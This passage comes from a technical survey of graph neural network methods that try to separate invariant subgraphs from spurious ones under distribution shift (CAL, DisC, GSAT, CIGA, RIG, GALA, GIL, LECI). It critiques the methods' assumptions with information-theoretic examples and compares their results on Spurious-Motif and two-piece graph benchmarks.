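The second term is meant to remove information about the label from the trivial part, which would help if the extractor had put the motif there. But its classifier is trained only on this term, so it can minimize the term by assigning equal probabilities to all classes, whatever the input. The motif could then remain in the trivial part without increasing the term. For the term to work, the classifier would have to be trained to predict the label from the trivial part while the extractor is trained to prevent this.

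Sui and colleagues tested CAL on synthetic graphs that each combine one of four motifs with one of two kinds of base. In SYN-0.9, the base is a tree for 90 per cent of the house motifs and 10 per cent of the other motifs.

| Network | Unbiased training data | SYN-0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 96.74 | 89.62 |
| GIN with CAL | 96.94 | 95.25 |
| GCN | 90.94 | 86.00 |
| GCN with CAL | 95.12 | 93.31 |

CAL recovers most of the accuracy that GIN loses to the bias. With GCN, more than half of the gain also appears on unbiased data, so much of it may come from the attention weights or extra layers. Accuracy fell markedly when each graph kept its own trivial vector, which suggests that the random pairing matters, but it stayed above that of plain GCN.

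The shortcut in this dataset is much weaker than in Spurious-Motif. A classifier using only the base would be right for 45 per cent of the SYN-0.9 training graphs, compared with 90 per cent at b = 0.9 in Spurious-Motif. Plain GIN therefore needs the motifs far more to fit the training data. CAL also gave small gains on real datasets such as NCI1, where it raised GIN's score from 82.71 to 83.89. Sui and colleagues take such gains as a sign that distribution shift is widespread. However, they evaluated these datasets by ten-fold cross-validation, with no deliberate shift, and the extra training terms could help for other reasons.

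### DisC and the feature that is easier to learn

DIR, GREA and CAL have little basis for determining which of two predictive parts is spurious. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, distinguish the two by assuming that the spurious part is easier to learn. Their method, DisC, trains one branch to rely on whatever is easy to learn and another to concentrate on the graphs that the first gets wrong.

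The biased branch is trained with generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the predicted probability of the true label and q lies between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, that factor is 0.96 for a graph with p = 0.95 and 0.12 for one with p = 0.05. The branch therefore learns mostly from graphs it already classifies well, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.

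The causal branch uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each graph weighted by

W = CE_biased / (CE_causal + CE_biased),

where CE is the cross-entropy of each branch on that graph. Suppose the causal branch still gives every true label a probability of 0.5, while the biased branch gives 0.95 for houses on trees and 0.05 for houses on wheels. The weights are then 0.07 and 0.81. If a tenth of the training graphs are exceptions like the house on a wheel, they supply 57 per cent of the total weight. ERM would give them 10 per cent.

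After an initial period, DisC also swaps the biased vectors between graphs. The causal branch keeps the original label, and the biased branch gets the label that came with the swapped vector, so the shortcut still holds in the biased branch but breaks in the causal one. Fan and colleagues delay the swaps because the causal and biased vectors first have to separate. When they applied a similar method designed for images, which has no edge mask, swapping seldom helped and sometimes reduced accuracy. They conclude that swapping poorly separated parts can act as noise.

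The main test used images of handwritten digits converted to graphs of at most 75 vertices, with a background color that matched the digit in 90 per cent of the training images. On test graphs with random background colors, GCN scored 28.97 per cent and DisC with GCN 78.14 per cent, while DIR stayed near the 10 per cent expected from guessing. DisC's gain is far larger than those reported in the DIR and CAL papers, but the shift changes only the vertices' attributes, not the graph structure.

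DisC may transfer less well to structural shift because it scores each edge using only the raw attributes of its two end vertices. These attributes are informative in the digit graphs, where they are position and color, but in Spurious-Motif they are random numbers, so scores based on them could not distinguish an edge of the house from an edge of the tree.

The assumption about ease of learning can also fail if a functional group is easier to recognize than the scaffold, because the biased branch will then learn the group. Mislabeled graphs are another problem, since they look like exceptions. If both branches give the recorded label a probability of 0.05, W is 0.5, about seven times the weight of an ordinary graph in the example.

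### What swapping cannot create

Swapping changes how often two parts occur together. At b = 0.9, 10 per cent of the houses are attached to a base other than their usual one, and random swaps raise that to two-thirds. If the split is right, this is enough to break the correlation. But the bases all come from training graphs, so swapping adds no new kinds or sizes of base. In Spurious-Motif, a house paired with a typical training base still makes a graph less than a third the size of the average test graph.

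All four methods also make the swap after the extractor has run, so the extractor processes only the original training graphs, in which houses are usually attached to trees. A house attached to a very large wheel can therefore make the extractor select the wrong subgraph before the classifier, which was trained with the swaps, receives its input.

DisC provides some contrary evidence. Fan and colleagues tested it on digits with background colors absent from training. DisC with GCN scored 77.70 per cent, almost the same as with familiar colors, while plain GCN scored 23.07 per cent. Swapping familiar colors can apparently help a network ignore color altogether, including new colors. However, the digits' shapes and the range of graph sizes did not change, so the extractor's task was easier than it would have been with a new kind of base.

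Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DIR may fail on spurious patterns missing from the memory bank, and they propose three remedies. If only the attributes are new, randomly changing the attributes of the stored remainders may be enough. If the structures are new, an expert in the subject could add likely structures to the bank, such as a star-shaped base. Failing that, the program could store the invariant subgraphs from training and search each test graph for similar patterns. The second remedy requires knowing in advance how the test graphs will differ, and Bevilacqua and colleagues put the same kind of knowledge into their graphon model.

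Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity*, argue that combining vectors does not produce enough variety. Their method, GRBE, combines the remainders of different graphs into new graphs, then attaches the invariant subgraphs to them. They report that it improves classification by an average of 6.11 per cent over earlier methods. This is harder with molecules, because joining arbitrary fragments can give an atom more bonds than it can form, which is why Sui and colleagues worked with vectors. Mixing can produce bases that no training graph has, such as a tree joined to a ladder, but the pieces still come from the training graphs.

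## Learning an invariant subgraph from mutual information

Swapping helps only if the extractor has already split the graph correctly. GSAT, CIGA and RIG, published between 2022 and 2025, leave the training graphs unchanged and focus on the split. All three search for a subgraph that carries a lot of information about the label, and each adds a different condition to exclude the spurious part.

### Entropy and the information bottleneck

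Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log P(y), measures how uncertain the value of Y is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and three equally common classes have an entropy of 1.585 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows A. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) = H(A) − H(A | Y).

In Spurious-Motif with b = 0.9, the motif determines the label, so it carries all 1.585 bits of the label's entropy. The base leaves 0.569 bits of uncertainty about the label, so it carries 1.016 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so we cannot tell from these numbers which part causes the label.

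Ordinary training already increases mutual information. If a classifier predicts from a subgraph G_S, then I(G_S; Y) is at least H(Y) minus the average cross-entropy loss, and lowering the loss raises this bound. But that does not exclude the base, because the motif and the base together also carry 1.585 bits. The information bottleneck therefore charges for whatever the subgraph reveals about the whole graph:

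maximize I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G).

If we represent each part only by its type, the motif carries 1.585 bits of information about G, and the motif and base together carry 2.154 bits. The motif alone then scores higher for any positive β.

### GSAT and noise on the edges

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, limit the information by deleting edges at random. Their method, GSAT (graph stochastic attention), has three steps:

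1. A GNN computes a vector for each vertex, and a small MLP turns the vectors at the two ends of an edge into a probability p.
2. In each training pass, the edge stays with probability p and otherwise disappears. A smooth approximation of this random choice lets gradients reach p.
3. The same GNN, with a different last layer, classifies the graph that remains.

The training loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the sum, over all edges, of

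p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

where r is usually 0.7. With natural logarithms, this penalty is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. An edge that does not affect the prediction therefore settles at 0.7. If all six edges of a house had that probability, the house would be intact in only 12 per cent of the passes, so the classification loss pushes their probabilities towards 1. Unlike DIR, GSAT does not fix the share of edges to keep.

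This noise hides small patterns better than large ones. A tree with 29 edges would keep about 20 of them at p = 0.7, and the classifier might still recognize it as a tree. The classifier could then use the base without any penalty. The penalty comes from an upper bound on I(G_S; G) that also contains a large constant training cannot change, so a low penalty does not mean the classifier receives little information about the graph.

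### Where the bottleneck's guarantee holds

The theorem for GSAT assumes that Y = f(G\*) + ε, where G\* is the invariant subgraph, f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of G. It concludes that G\* maximizes the bottleneck objective for every β from 0 to 1. In the proof, Miao and colleagues show that maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing

(1 − β) I(G; Y | G_S) + β I(G; G_S | Y).

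Neither term can be negative, so a subgraph that makes both zero is optimal. The first term is zero for G\* if the rest of the graph adds no information about the label given G\*. This is the FIIF condition. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck works under FIIF but not under PIIF.

The second term is zero only if the label determines G\*. Miao and colleagues infer this from the invertibility of f, but the inference can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose there are two equally common motifs and a quarter of the labels are wrong. This is additive noise if the classes are 0 and 1 and addition is modulo 2. The motif carries 0.19 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so its objective is 0.19 − β. An empty subgraph scores 0, which is better for any β above 0.19. The theorem as stated therefore needs both FIIF and labels clean enough to determine the invariant subgraph.

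The earlier three-class PIIF example shows the other failure. The motif matches the label 75 per cent of the time and carries 0.524 bits about it, while the base matches 90 per cent of the time and carries 1.016 bits. Each carries 1.585 bits about the graph, so the base scores better than the motif on the bottleneck objective at every β.

### How GSAT did on Spurious-Motif

Spurious-Motif fits the theorem well because its labels are clean and its shift is FIIF. Miao and colleagues measured accuracy and used ROC-AUC to measure how well p separates motif edges from the rest. The table gives the results at b = 0.9.

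| Network | Accuracy | Motif recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 38.57 ± 2.31 | – |
| GIN with GSAT | 44.22 ± 5.57 | 71.97 |
| GIN with noise but no penalty | 49.84 ± 5.45 | 66.31 |
| GIN with penalty but no noise | 37.98 ± 2.64 | 55.27 |
| PNA | 61.40 ± 3.56 | – |
| PNA with GSAT | 57.01 ± 2.95 | 88.66 |

With GIN, GSAT gained about six points, and it gained more without the penalty that represents the bottleneck. However, the penalty raised accuracy from 45.97 to 51.86 at b = 0.5, and it improved motif recovery at every level of bias. Randomly deleting edges seems to have contributed more to accuracy than limiting information did.

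The choice of GNN mattered more than either. Plain PNA scored 17 points higher than GIN with GSAT, and adding GSAT to PNA lowered its accuracy even though the edge scores distinguished the motif very well. GSAT compared more favorably on the network that Wu and colleagues had used for DIR, where it scored 53.11, compared with 39.87 for DIR and 33.61 for ERM.

### CIGA puts labels in place of environments

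Chen and colleagues start from a different condition. Their method, CIGA (causality inspired invariant graph learning), has an extractor that selects a subgraph Ĝ_c and a classifier that predicts from it. The ideal objective is

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y), with Ĝ_c independent of the environment E.

The first part is not enough by itself. Under FIIF, a piece of the base may be as informative as a piece of the motif and take its place. Under PIIF, the base has information about the label that the motif lacks, so including it raises I(Ĝ_c; Y). The independence condition would exclude the base in both cases, but E is unobserved. Chen and colleagues replace the condition in three steps:

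1. Take two graphs that have the same cause C but come from different environments. Their invariant subgraphs have a common origin, while their spurious subgraphs vary with E. The extracted subgraphs should therefore share as much information as possible. Subgraphs from graphs with different causes should share as little as possible, because anything they have in common may come from the environment.
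2. C is also unobserved, so the label takes its place. Two graphs with the same label replace two graphs with the same cause. The condition should hold for every pair of environments, so the environments drop out of the formula.
3. The requirement for graphs with different causes also drops out, because maximizing I(Ĝ_c; Y) already keeps the classes apart.

The result is version 1 of CIGA:

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y), where Ĝ_c maximizes I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) among subgraphs of size at most s_c.

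Here G̃_c is the subgraph extracted from another training graph with the same label. Without the size limit, the whole graph would be a solution.

Taken literally, the conditional term cannot select anything. If the second graph is a random draw from those with the same label, the two graphs are independent given that label, and I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) is zero for every extractor. What CIGA maximizes in practice is a contrastive estimate:

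K = average of log [ exp φ(h, h̃) / (exp φ(h, h̃) + Σᵢ exp φ(h, hᵢ)) ].

The vectors h and h̃ represent subgraphs from two graphs with the same label, hᵢ represent subgraphs from graphs with other labels, and φ is cosine similarity. K is high when subgraphs are similar within a class and different between classes. It therefore measures the label information that the two subgraphs share, which can be well above zero.

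In Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, K averages −0.31 if the extractor selects the motif and −0.43 if it selects the base. This assumes that φ is 1 for two parts of the same type and 0 otherwise, and that each comparison uses one graph from another class. K is higher for the motif because two graphs with the same label always have the same motif, but they have the same base only 81.5 per cent of the time.

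### Version 2 and the hinge term

The size of the invariant subgraph is usually unknown, and it may differ between graphs. Version 2 replaces the size limit with a reward for information in the remainder, Ĝ_s:

maximize I(Ĝ_c; Y) + I(Ĝ_s; Y), where Ĝ_c maximizes I(Ĝ_c; G̃_c | Y) and I(Ĝ_s; Y) ≤ I(Ĝ_c; Y).

If the extracted subgraph includes part of the base, the remainder loses information about the label and the sum falls. The inequality is meant to stop the extractor from leaving the motif in the remainder.

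Chen and colleagues implement the reward and the inequality together as a hinge term. Let R_c and R_s be the losses on one graph when the prediction comes from the extracted subgraph and from the remainder. The hinge term is R_s if R_c ≤ R_s, and 0 otherwise. Training thus improves the remainder's prediction only on graphs where it is no better than the subgraph's. The full loss is the average of R_c, minus α times K, plus γ times the average hinge term, where α and γ are weights. (One formula in the appendix has the inequality reversed, but the main text and the full loss agree on this direction.)

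### What the theorem assumes

Under Theorem 3.1, every solution of version 1 minimizes the largest risk over all environments, provided that all invariant subgraphs have the same known size. For version 2, the theorem gives the same conclusion without the condition on size. Both parts rest on these assumptions:

- The graphs follow the causal model, with either FIIF or PIIF.
- The functions that generate G_c from C, and G from its two parts, are invertible.
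- Every training environment supplies the same number of graphs.
- H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y), so the label leaves no more uncertainty about the invariant features than about the spurious ones.

The third assumption extends the proof from pairs of graphs in the pooled data to pairs from every combination of environments. Checking this assumption requires knowing the environments. The proof also requires one graph's invariant subgraph to give information about the other's beyond what the label gives, but two graphs drawn independently with the same label do not meet this condition. The theorem therefore supports the contrastive loss less strongly than its wording suggests.

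The entropy assumption should ensure that I(S; Y) ≤ I(C; Y), so that the correct split satisfies the inequality in version 2. The table compares two cases, with all quantities except K in bits. In the first, labels are clean and the base matches the motif 90 per cent of the time. In the second, the PIIF example, the base predicts the label better than the motif does.

| | Clean labels, FIIF | Noisy labels, PIIF |
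|---|---|---|
| I(C; Y), motif and label | 1.585 | 0.524 |
| I(S; Y), base and label | 1.016 | 1.016 |
| H(C \| Y) | 0 | 1.061 |
| H(S \| Y) | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| K if the extractor selects the motif | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| K if the extractor selects the base | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Version 2, motif extracted and base left | 2.601, allowed | 1.540, not allowed |
| Version 2, base extracted and motif left | 2.601, not allowed | 1.540, allowed |

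In the PIIF column, the correct split violates the inequality and the reverse split satisfies it. K also favors the base, so nothing in the objective corrects the mistake.

Chen and colleagues' assumption excludes this case, because 1.061 is greater than 0.569. But if every base comes in two equally common sizes that have nothing to do with the label, H(S | Y) rises by one bit to 1.569 and the assumption holds. I(S; Y) is still 1.016, and the inequality still rules out the correct split.

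The gap arises because the proof writes I(C; Y) as H(Y) − H(C | Y). The correct expression is H(C) − H(C | Y), and similarly for S, so comparing the conditional entropies is not enough. Spurious parts of real graphs vary in many ways unrelated to the label, so the entropy assumption is easy to satisfy but is weak evidence that C is more informative about Y than S is. The error does not matter under FIIF, where S can be informative about Y only through C, so I(S; Y) ≤ I(C; Y). Under PIIF, this inequality has to be assumed separately.

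Experiments show the same pattern as the small case. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) separately varied the strength of the invariant and spurious correlations in synthetic data called two-piece graphs. CIGA performed well when the invariant correlation was stronger, but its accuracy fell sharply when the spurious correlation was stronger.

### CIGA's synthetic tests

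Chen and colleagues tested CIGA on their own version of Spurious-Motif. They also made a mixed version in which vertex attributes match the label as often as the bases match the motifs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Method | Structure, bias 0.33 | Structure, bias 0.90 | Mixed, bias 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.49 ± 3.50 | 49.64 ± 4.63 | 41.36 ± 3.29 |
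| DIR | 58.73 ± 11.9 | 41.90 ± 9.39 | 38.58 ± 5.88 |
| ASAP | 64.87 ± 13.8 | 57.29 ± 14.5 | 50.45 ± 4.90 |
| CNC | 70.44 ± 2.55 | 50.25 ± 10.7 | 41.58 ± 1.90 |
| CIGA, version 1 | 71.07 ± 3.60 | 51.78 ± 7.29 | 49.01 ± 9.92 |
| CIGA, version 2 | 77.33 ± 9.13 | 63.41 ± 7.38 | 54.25 ± 5.38 |

ASAP is a pooling method that selects parts of a graph without a causal objective, and CNC uses a contrastive loss without extracting a subgraph. ERM trained on shuffled data, where the training and test graphs have the same distribution, scored 88.70 ± 0.17 on the structural task.

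At bias 0.90, version 1 scores only about two points above ERM, which is well within one standard deviation, and it scores below ASAP. Version 2 scores almost 14 points above ERM. That gain is probably real even with a handful of runs, but it closes only about a third of the gap to ERM on shuffled data.

Most of the improvement may have little to do with spurious correlation. At bias 0.33 the base is unrelated to the label, yet version 2 beat ERM by almost 18 points, a larger gain than at bias 0.90. When bias rose from 0.33 to 0.90, accuracy fell by 9.9 points for ERM, 13.9 for version 2 and 19.3 for version 1. CIGA therefore raised accuracy overall without making the network less sensitive to the strength of the pairing. CNC came within a point of version 1 at bias 0.33, so the contrastive loss alone may account for most of version 1's gain there. This loss could help the network recognize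 motifs in larger graphs.

The results were somewhat better on the mixed data, where Version 1 beat CNC by more than seven points at bias 0.90. This suggests that extracting a subgraph helps when attributes are misleading too.

These experiments do not test whether version 2 works without a known subgraph size. Chen and colleagues used the same fixed share of edges for both versions, 25 per cent on Spurious-Motif, to isolate the effect of the hinge term. On the real datasets, they chose the share by validation performance. The validation graphs for the synthetic tasks had no spurious pairing, so selecting models by their performance on these graphs already favored networks that did not rely on the base.

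### Information that both parts share

Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, argue that I(Ĝ_s; Y) is the wrong quantity to maximize because it mixes two kinds of information. They use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources A and B have about Y into four parts: unique information available only from A, unique information available only from B, redundant information (Red) available from either source, and synergy available only from the two together. To define unique information, they consider every joint distribution that keeps each source's relation to Y unchanged. The information unique to A, Uni(Y: A | B), is the smallest value of I(Y; A | B) among these distributions. The redundant information is then I(Y; A) − Uni(Y: A | B).

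In the FIIF column of the table above, all 1.016 bits in the base are redundant, and the motif has another 0.569 bits of its own. A remainder that contains only the base therefore has no unique information. Version 2 of CIGA nevertheless rewards unique information in the remainder, which could pull part of the motif into it. Under PIIF, Halder and colleagues object that the spurious part may be more informative than the cause, so the inequality can push the extractor in the wrong direction. The small case illustrates the same problem.

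Their method, RIG (redundancy-guided invariant graph learning), drops the inequality and rewards only redundant information:

maximize I(Y; Ĝ_c) + Red(Y: Ĝ_c, Ĝ_s), where Ĝ_c also satisfies a contrastive condition.

Swapping the two subgraphs does not change their redundancy, so only the first term distinguishes a split from its reverse. This favors the correct split in the FIIF example, where it scores 2.601 and the reverse scores 2.032. In the PIIF example, the redundant part is 0.524 bits, and the reverse wrongly scores higher, at 1.540 compared with 1.047 for the correct split. The new term therefore does not solve the problem of a dominant spurious part, which the contrastive condition has to solve instead.

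RIG takes that condition from GALA, the method proposed along with the two-piece graphs. An assistant network trained by ERM tends to rely on whichever feature dominates. If the base dominates, the assistant classifies houses on trees correctly but misclassifies houses on wheels. The contrastive loss then compares subgraphs of the same class across these two groups. In each pair, the bases differ but the motifs can still match, so K now favors the motif.

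Redundancy is hard to compute, so RIG estimates a lower bound. After a warm-up on ordinary classification, training alternates between two steps:

1. With the extractor frozen, one encoder processes the extracted subgraph and another processes the remainder. They learn to produce matching outputs while the remainder's output predicts the label. What they agree on is the estimate of the shared information.
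2. With these two encoders frozen, the extractor and the main classifier learn to lower the classification loss from the subgraph, the loss from the remainder and the contrastive loss.

The second step has no penalty for disagreement between the two encoders. The extractor can therefore improve the remainder's prediction with information that is not shared, which RIG was supposed to avoid. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence.

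They tested RIG on the two-piece graphs with five runs per method. In each heading, the first number is the strength of the invariant correlation and the second is the strength of the spurious correlation.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.36 ± 0.80 | 50.77 ± 3.40 | 42.09 ± 2.23 |
| GSAT | 81.25 ± 0.38 | 46.71 ± 2.00 | 36.45 ± 1.04 |
| CIGA, version 2 | 74.41 ± 7.27 | 49.24 ± 7.70 | 38.57 ± 5.20 |
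| GALA | 83.25 ± 0.88 | 76.51 ± 1.93 | 64.44 ± 4.83 |
| RIG | 83.03 ± 0.58 | 77.82 ± 1.78 | 65.56 ± 4.49 |

CIGA scored below ERM in all three columns, and GSAT scored below ERM in the two where the spurious correlation was the stronger one. RIG and GALA both did far better in those two columns, with RIG ahead of GALA by little more than one point. When Halder and colleagues removed the step that estimates redundancy, RIG's accuracy with strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 fell from 77.82 to 77.00. Nearly all of RIG's advantage over CIGA therefore seems to come from GALA's way of choosing pairs.

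Halder and colleagues tested RIG on six drug-binding datasets and a graph version of Colored MNIST, and it had the highest average on six of the seven. Its lead over the next-best method on those six ranged from 0.05 to 1.10 points, about one standard deviation at most. They also tuned an extra weight in RIG over seven values for each dataset, which could explain part of this small lead.

They also examined the split, using strengths of 0.8 and 0.9. RIG's remainder predicted the label with 56.77 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.33 for GALA's, which is chance. Halder and colleagues read the shared information as a sign that RIG separates the two parts successfully. But if the bases in the test graphs are unrelated to the label, as they are in Spurious-Motif, a remainder containing only the base could not do better than chance, so RIG's remainder would have to contain part of the motif.

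## Obtaining environments without labels

CIGA works when the motif predicts the label better than the base does, and fails in the opposite case. The training graphs show which part is the better predictor, but not which part causes the label. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* proves that no method can identify the cause from these graphs without further assumptions, because two different causes can produce the same pooled data.

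### Two causes, one dataset

Suppose two classes are equally common, and every graph has two parts, A and B, each with one form per class. Each part matches the label 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other given the label. Swapping the names of A and B would not change these data, so we cannot tell from them which part is the cause.

Environment labels can distinguish A from B even though both match the label equally often overall. The table divides the same graphs into two environments of equal size. A matches the label 80 per cent of the time in both, while B matches it 90 per cent of the time in the first and 70 per cent in the second.

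| Share of graphs in which | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts match the label | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only A matches | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only B matches | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither matches | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Given the first two columns, IRM or V-REx can reject B because its reliability changes. If B were the cause and A's reliability varied between 90 and 70 per cent, the two middle rows would swap in both environments, but the pooled column would stay the same. An algorithm that receives only the pooled column treats the two cases alike, so it must be wrong in one of them, however many graphs it has.

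Inferring the environments does not solve this problem. An algorithm could divide the pooled graphs so that only B's reliability varies across environments, but it could equally well divide them so that only A's varies, and nothing in the data favors either division.

### Two conditions and what they leave open

The paper proposes two conditions under which learning without environment labels should be possible. Variation sufficiency requires the association between every spurious subgraph and the label to differ between at least two training environments. If a base matched the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment, its association with the label would be as invariant as the motif's, and even a method given the environment labels could not use invariance to tell them apart. Variation consistency requires H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y) in every training environment, which is meant to ensure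 that the same part of the graph is always the better predictor. The example above violates this intention, since B is the better predictor in one environment and the worse one in the other. The paper argues that such reversals are rare in chemistry, because the way chemists collect data seldom makes a scaffold a better predictor than a functional group.

Ruling out ties does not solve the problem, however. In the next table, both columns satisfy both conditions.

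| | A is the cause | B is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A matches the label in environments 1 and 2 | 80%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| B matches the label in environments 1 and 2 | 75%, 65% | 70%, 70% |
| Pooled rates for A and B | 80%, 70% | 80%, 70% |

Within each environment the parts are again independent given the label, so the pooled data match completely, not just in these two rates. The better predictor is causal in one column and spurious in the other. The paper's impossibility proof covers unequal rates like these. The two conditions may be necessary, but a method that satisfies them still needs additional information.

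### GALA and its assistant

GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), the source of RIG's contrastive condition, tries to get that information from the mistakes of an assistant network trained by ERM. If the assistant relies on the base, a house on a tree and a house on a wheel get different predictions despite having the same label, so GALA pulls their extracted subgraphs together. It pushes apart the subgraphs extracted from a house on a tree and a crane on a tree, which get the same prediction despite having different labels. The base is misleading in both comparisons, so the extractor does better by selecting the motif.

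In the table of unequal rates, an ideal assistant model predicts from A whenever A and B disagree, because A is more reliable, so it misclassifies exactly the graphs in which A does not match the label. Two graphs of the same class, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, never have the same form of A, but they have the same form of B 58 per cent of the time. GALA therefore selects B in both columns, which is correct only in the second. GALA's theorem excludes this case through a further assumption that the two groups of graphs differ suitably in their spurious subgraphs, which nobody can verify from pooled data.

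The experiments used the two-piece graphs from the previous section. The headings give the strengths of the invariant and spurious correlations. The scores are percentage accuracy on test graphs whose bases are unrelated to the label.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.33 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
| Extractor trained by ERM | 83.84 | 53.37 | 38.28 |
| MoleOOD | 49.93 | 38.49 | 34.81 |
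| GIL | 83.51 | 51.76 | 40.07 |
| CIGA, version 1 | 84.03 | 57.87 | 43.62 |
| GALA | 84.27 | 76.42 | 72.50 |

MoleOOD and GIL both infer environment labels, but neither beats an extractor with no invariance objective in the first two columns. In the last two columns, GALA leads by far more than the spread between runs, although Halder and colleagues obtained only 64.44 for it with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9.

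GALA also does well in the first column, where the argument above predicts that an ideal assistant would mislead it. The paper suggests that a real assistant may learn something of both parts. The validation graphs may also have helped. Their spurious correlation is 0.2 weaker than in training, and the paper used accuracy on them to choose GALA's penalty weight and type of assistant. They therefore serve as a second environment, even though no training graph has an environment label. The other methods had the same validation graphs, so this does not explain why GALA outperforms those methods.

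On six drug-binding datasets, GALA's ROC-AUC was 0.8 to 3.8 points higher than ERM's, with an average gain of 2.2. The gain was much larger on a graph version of Colored MNIST, from 21.56 to 68.94 per cent, where color predicted the training labels better than shape did. The validation graphs for that dataset had the same reversed colors as the test graphs. IRM and V-REx received two random halves of the training data as environments throughout, so the comparison does not show how well they could perform with real environments.

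### GIL and environments from clusters

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, infer environments by grouping graphs whose spurious parts look alike. Their method, GIL, repeats four steps:

1. One GNN scores the edges, and a fixed share with the highest scores becomes the estimated invariant subgraph.
2. A second GNN turns each remainder into a vector.
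3. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into a chosen number of clusters, and each cluster serves as an environment.
4. The training loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, for differences between these environments. Its gradient changes the extractor, which changes the remainders and the next set of clusters.

If the extractor first selects the base, the remainders are motifs and the clusters group the graphs by motif. In Spurious-Motif, each cluster then contains a single class. With b = 0.9, a classifier that uses the base misclassifies 10 per cent of the graphs in every cluster, so comparing losses across clusters reveals no problem.

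A penalty that compares the label's association with the extracted part would detect a difference, but it can favor the wrong part under PIIF. In the earlier example with noisy labels, the motif matches the label 75 per cent of the time, and the base matches it 90 per cent of the time.

| Extracted part | Clusters group graphs by | Probability of "house" given the extracted part |
|---|---|---|
| House motif | Base | 98% with a tree, 24% with another base |
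| Tree base | Motif | 98% with a house, 72% with another motif |

In the first row, the base looks more stable than the motif even though the split is right and the clusters are perfect. Grouping by the base selects on a consequence of the label, much like grouping compounds by whether chemists chose to study them further. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the label noise is independent of the whole graph, which amounts to assuming fully informative invariant features (FIIF).

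Li and colleagues tested the environments they inferred by clustering by replacing them with the true ones on a smaller version of Spurious-Motif, with 1,500 training graphs. At a bias of 0.9, accuracy was 46.04 per cent with the inferred environments and 46.23 per cent with the true ones. At a bias of 1/3, it was 55.44 and 55.42 per cent. They take this as evidence that the clustering works, and they report that the inferred environments largely agree with the true ones.

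The result may instead mean that the environments hardly matter. Validation selected λ = 0.00001, the smallest of three candidates, so the penalty would have to reach 1,000 to add 0.01 to the loss. If the true environments are the three bases, as the choice of three clusters suggests, each base occurs in only one environment, so the penalty cannot test whether a base's relationship to the label changes between environments. Accuracy fell by more than nine points as the bias rose, even with the true environments.

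### LECI and environment labels as a test

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that inferring environments is often unnecessary because benchmarks for graph distribution shift usually supply them. Their method, LECI, splits each graph into an extracted subgraph and a remainder, then uses the labels to check that the subgraph is independent of the environment and the remainder is independent of the class.

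LECI trains a discriminator for each requirement. One learns to predict the environment from the extracted subgraph Ĝ_c, and the other learns to predict the class from the remainder. LECI trains the extractor to help the main classifier and to make both discriminators fail. It does the latter by reversing the sign of the discriminators' gradients before they reach the extractor.

The mathematics of the first test is short. The mutual information between environment and subgraph is

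I(E; Ĝ_c) = H(E) − H(E | Ĝ_c).

The mutual information between the environment E and the subgraph Ĝ_c is H(E) − H(E | Ĝ_c). H(E) is constant, and H(E | Ĝ_c) is the lowest cross-entropy loss a discriminator can reach when predicting E from Ĝ_c. Raising the loss of an optimal discriminator therefore lowers the mutual information, which is zero only when the subgraph is independent of the environment.

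Suppose one environment contains only wheels and the other only ladders, while houses are equally common in both. Any piece of a wheel identifies the environment, so the first test removes it. An empty subgraph would also pass this test, as would the roof of a house without its walls. The classification loss and the second test discourage such omissions, because motif edges left in the remainder help predict the class. The second test's discriminator is the label adversary that CAL lacks.

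This example is a covariate shift, the setting for which Gui and colleagues designed LECI. Under FIIF and PIIF, the base predicts the class, so a remainder containing the whole base cannot be independent of the class. In these cases, Gui and colleagues relax the second requirement so that, among remainders containing the whole base, the base alone should carry the least information about the class. The first test has to keep the base out of the extracted subgraph.

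That test fails in the symmetric example from the start of this section. Both forms of B are equally common in both environments, and only their pairing with the label changes, so the discriminator cannot infer the environment from B alone. A and B also predict the pooled labels equally well. LECI therefore cannot distinguish between A and B, although IRM and V-REx can with the same environment labels. Gui and colleagues' lemma excludes this case by assuming that every part outside the invariant subgraph is associated with the environment.

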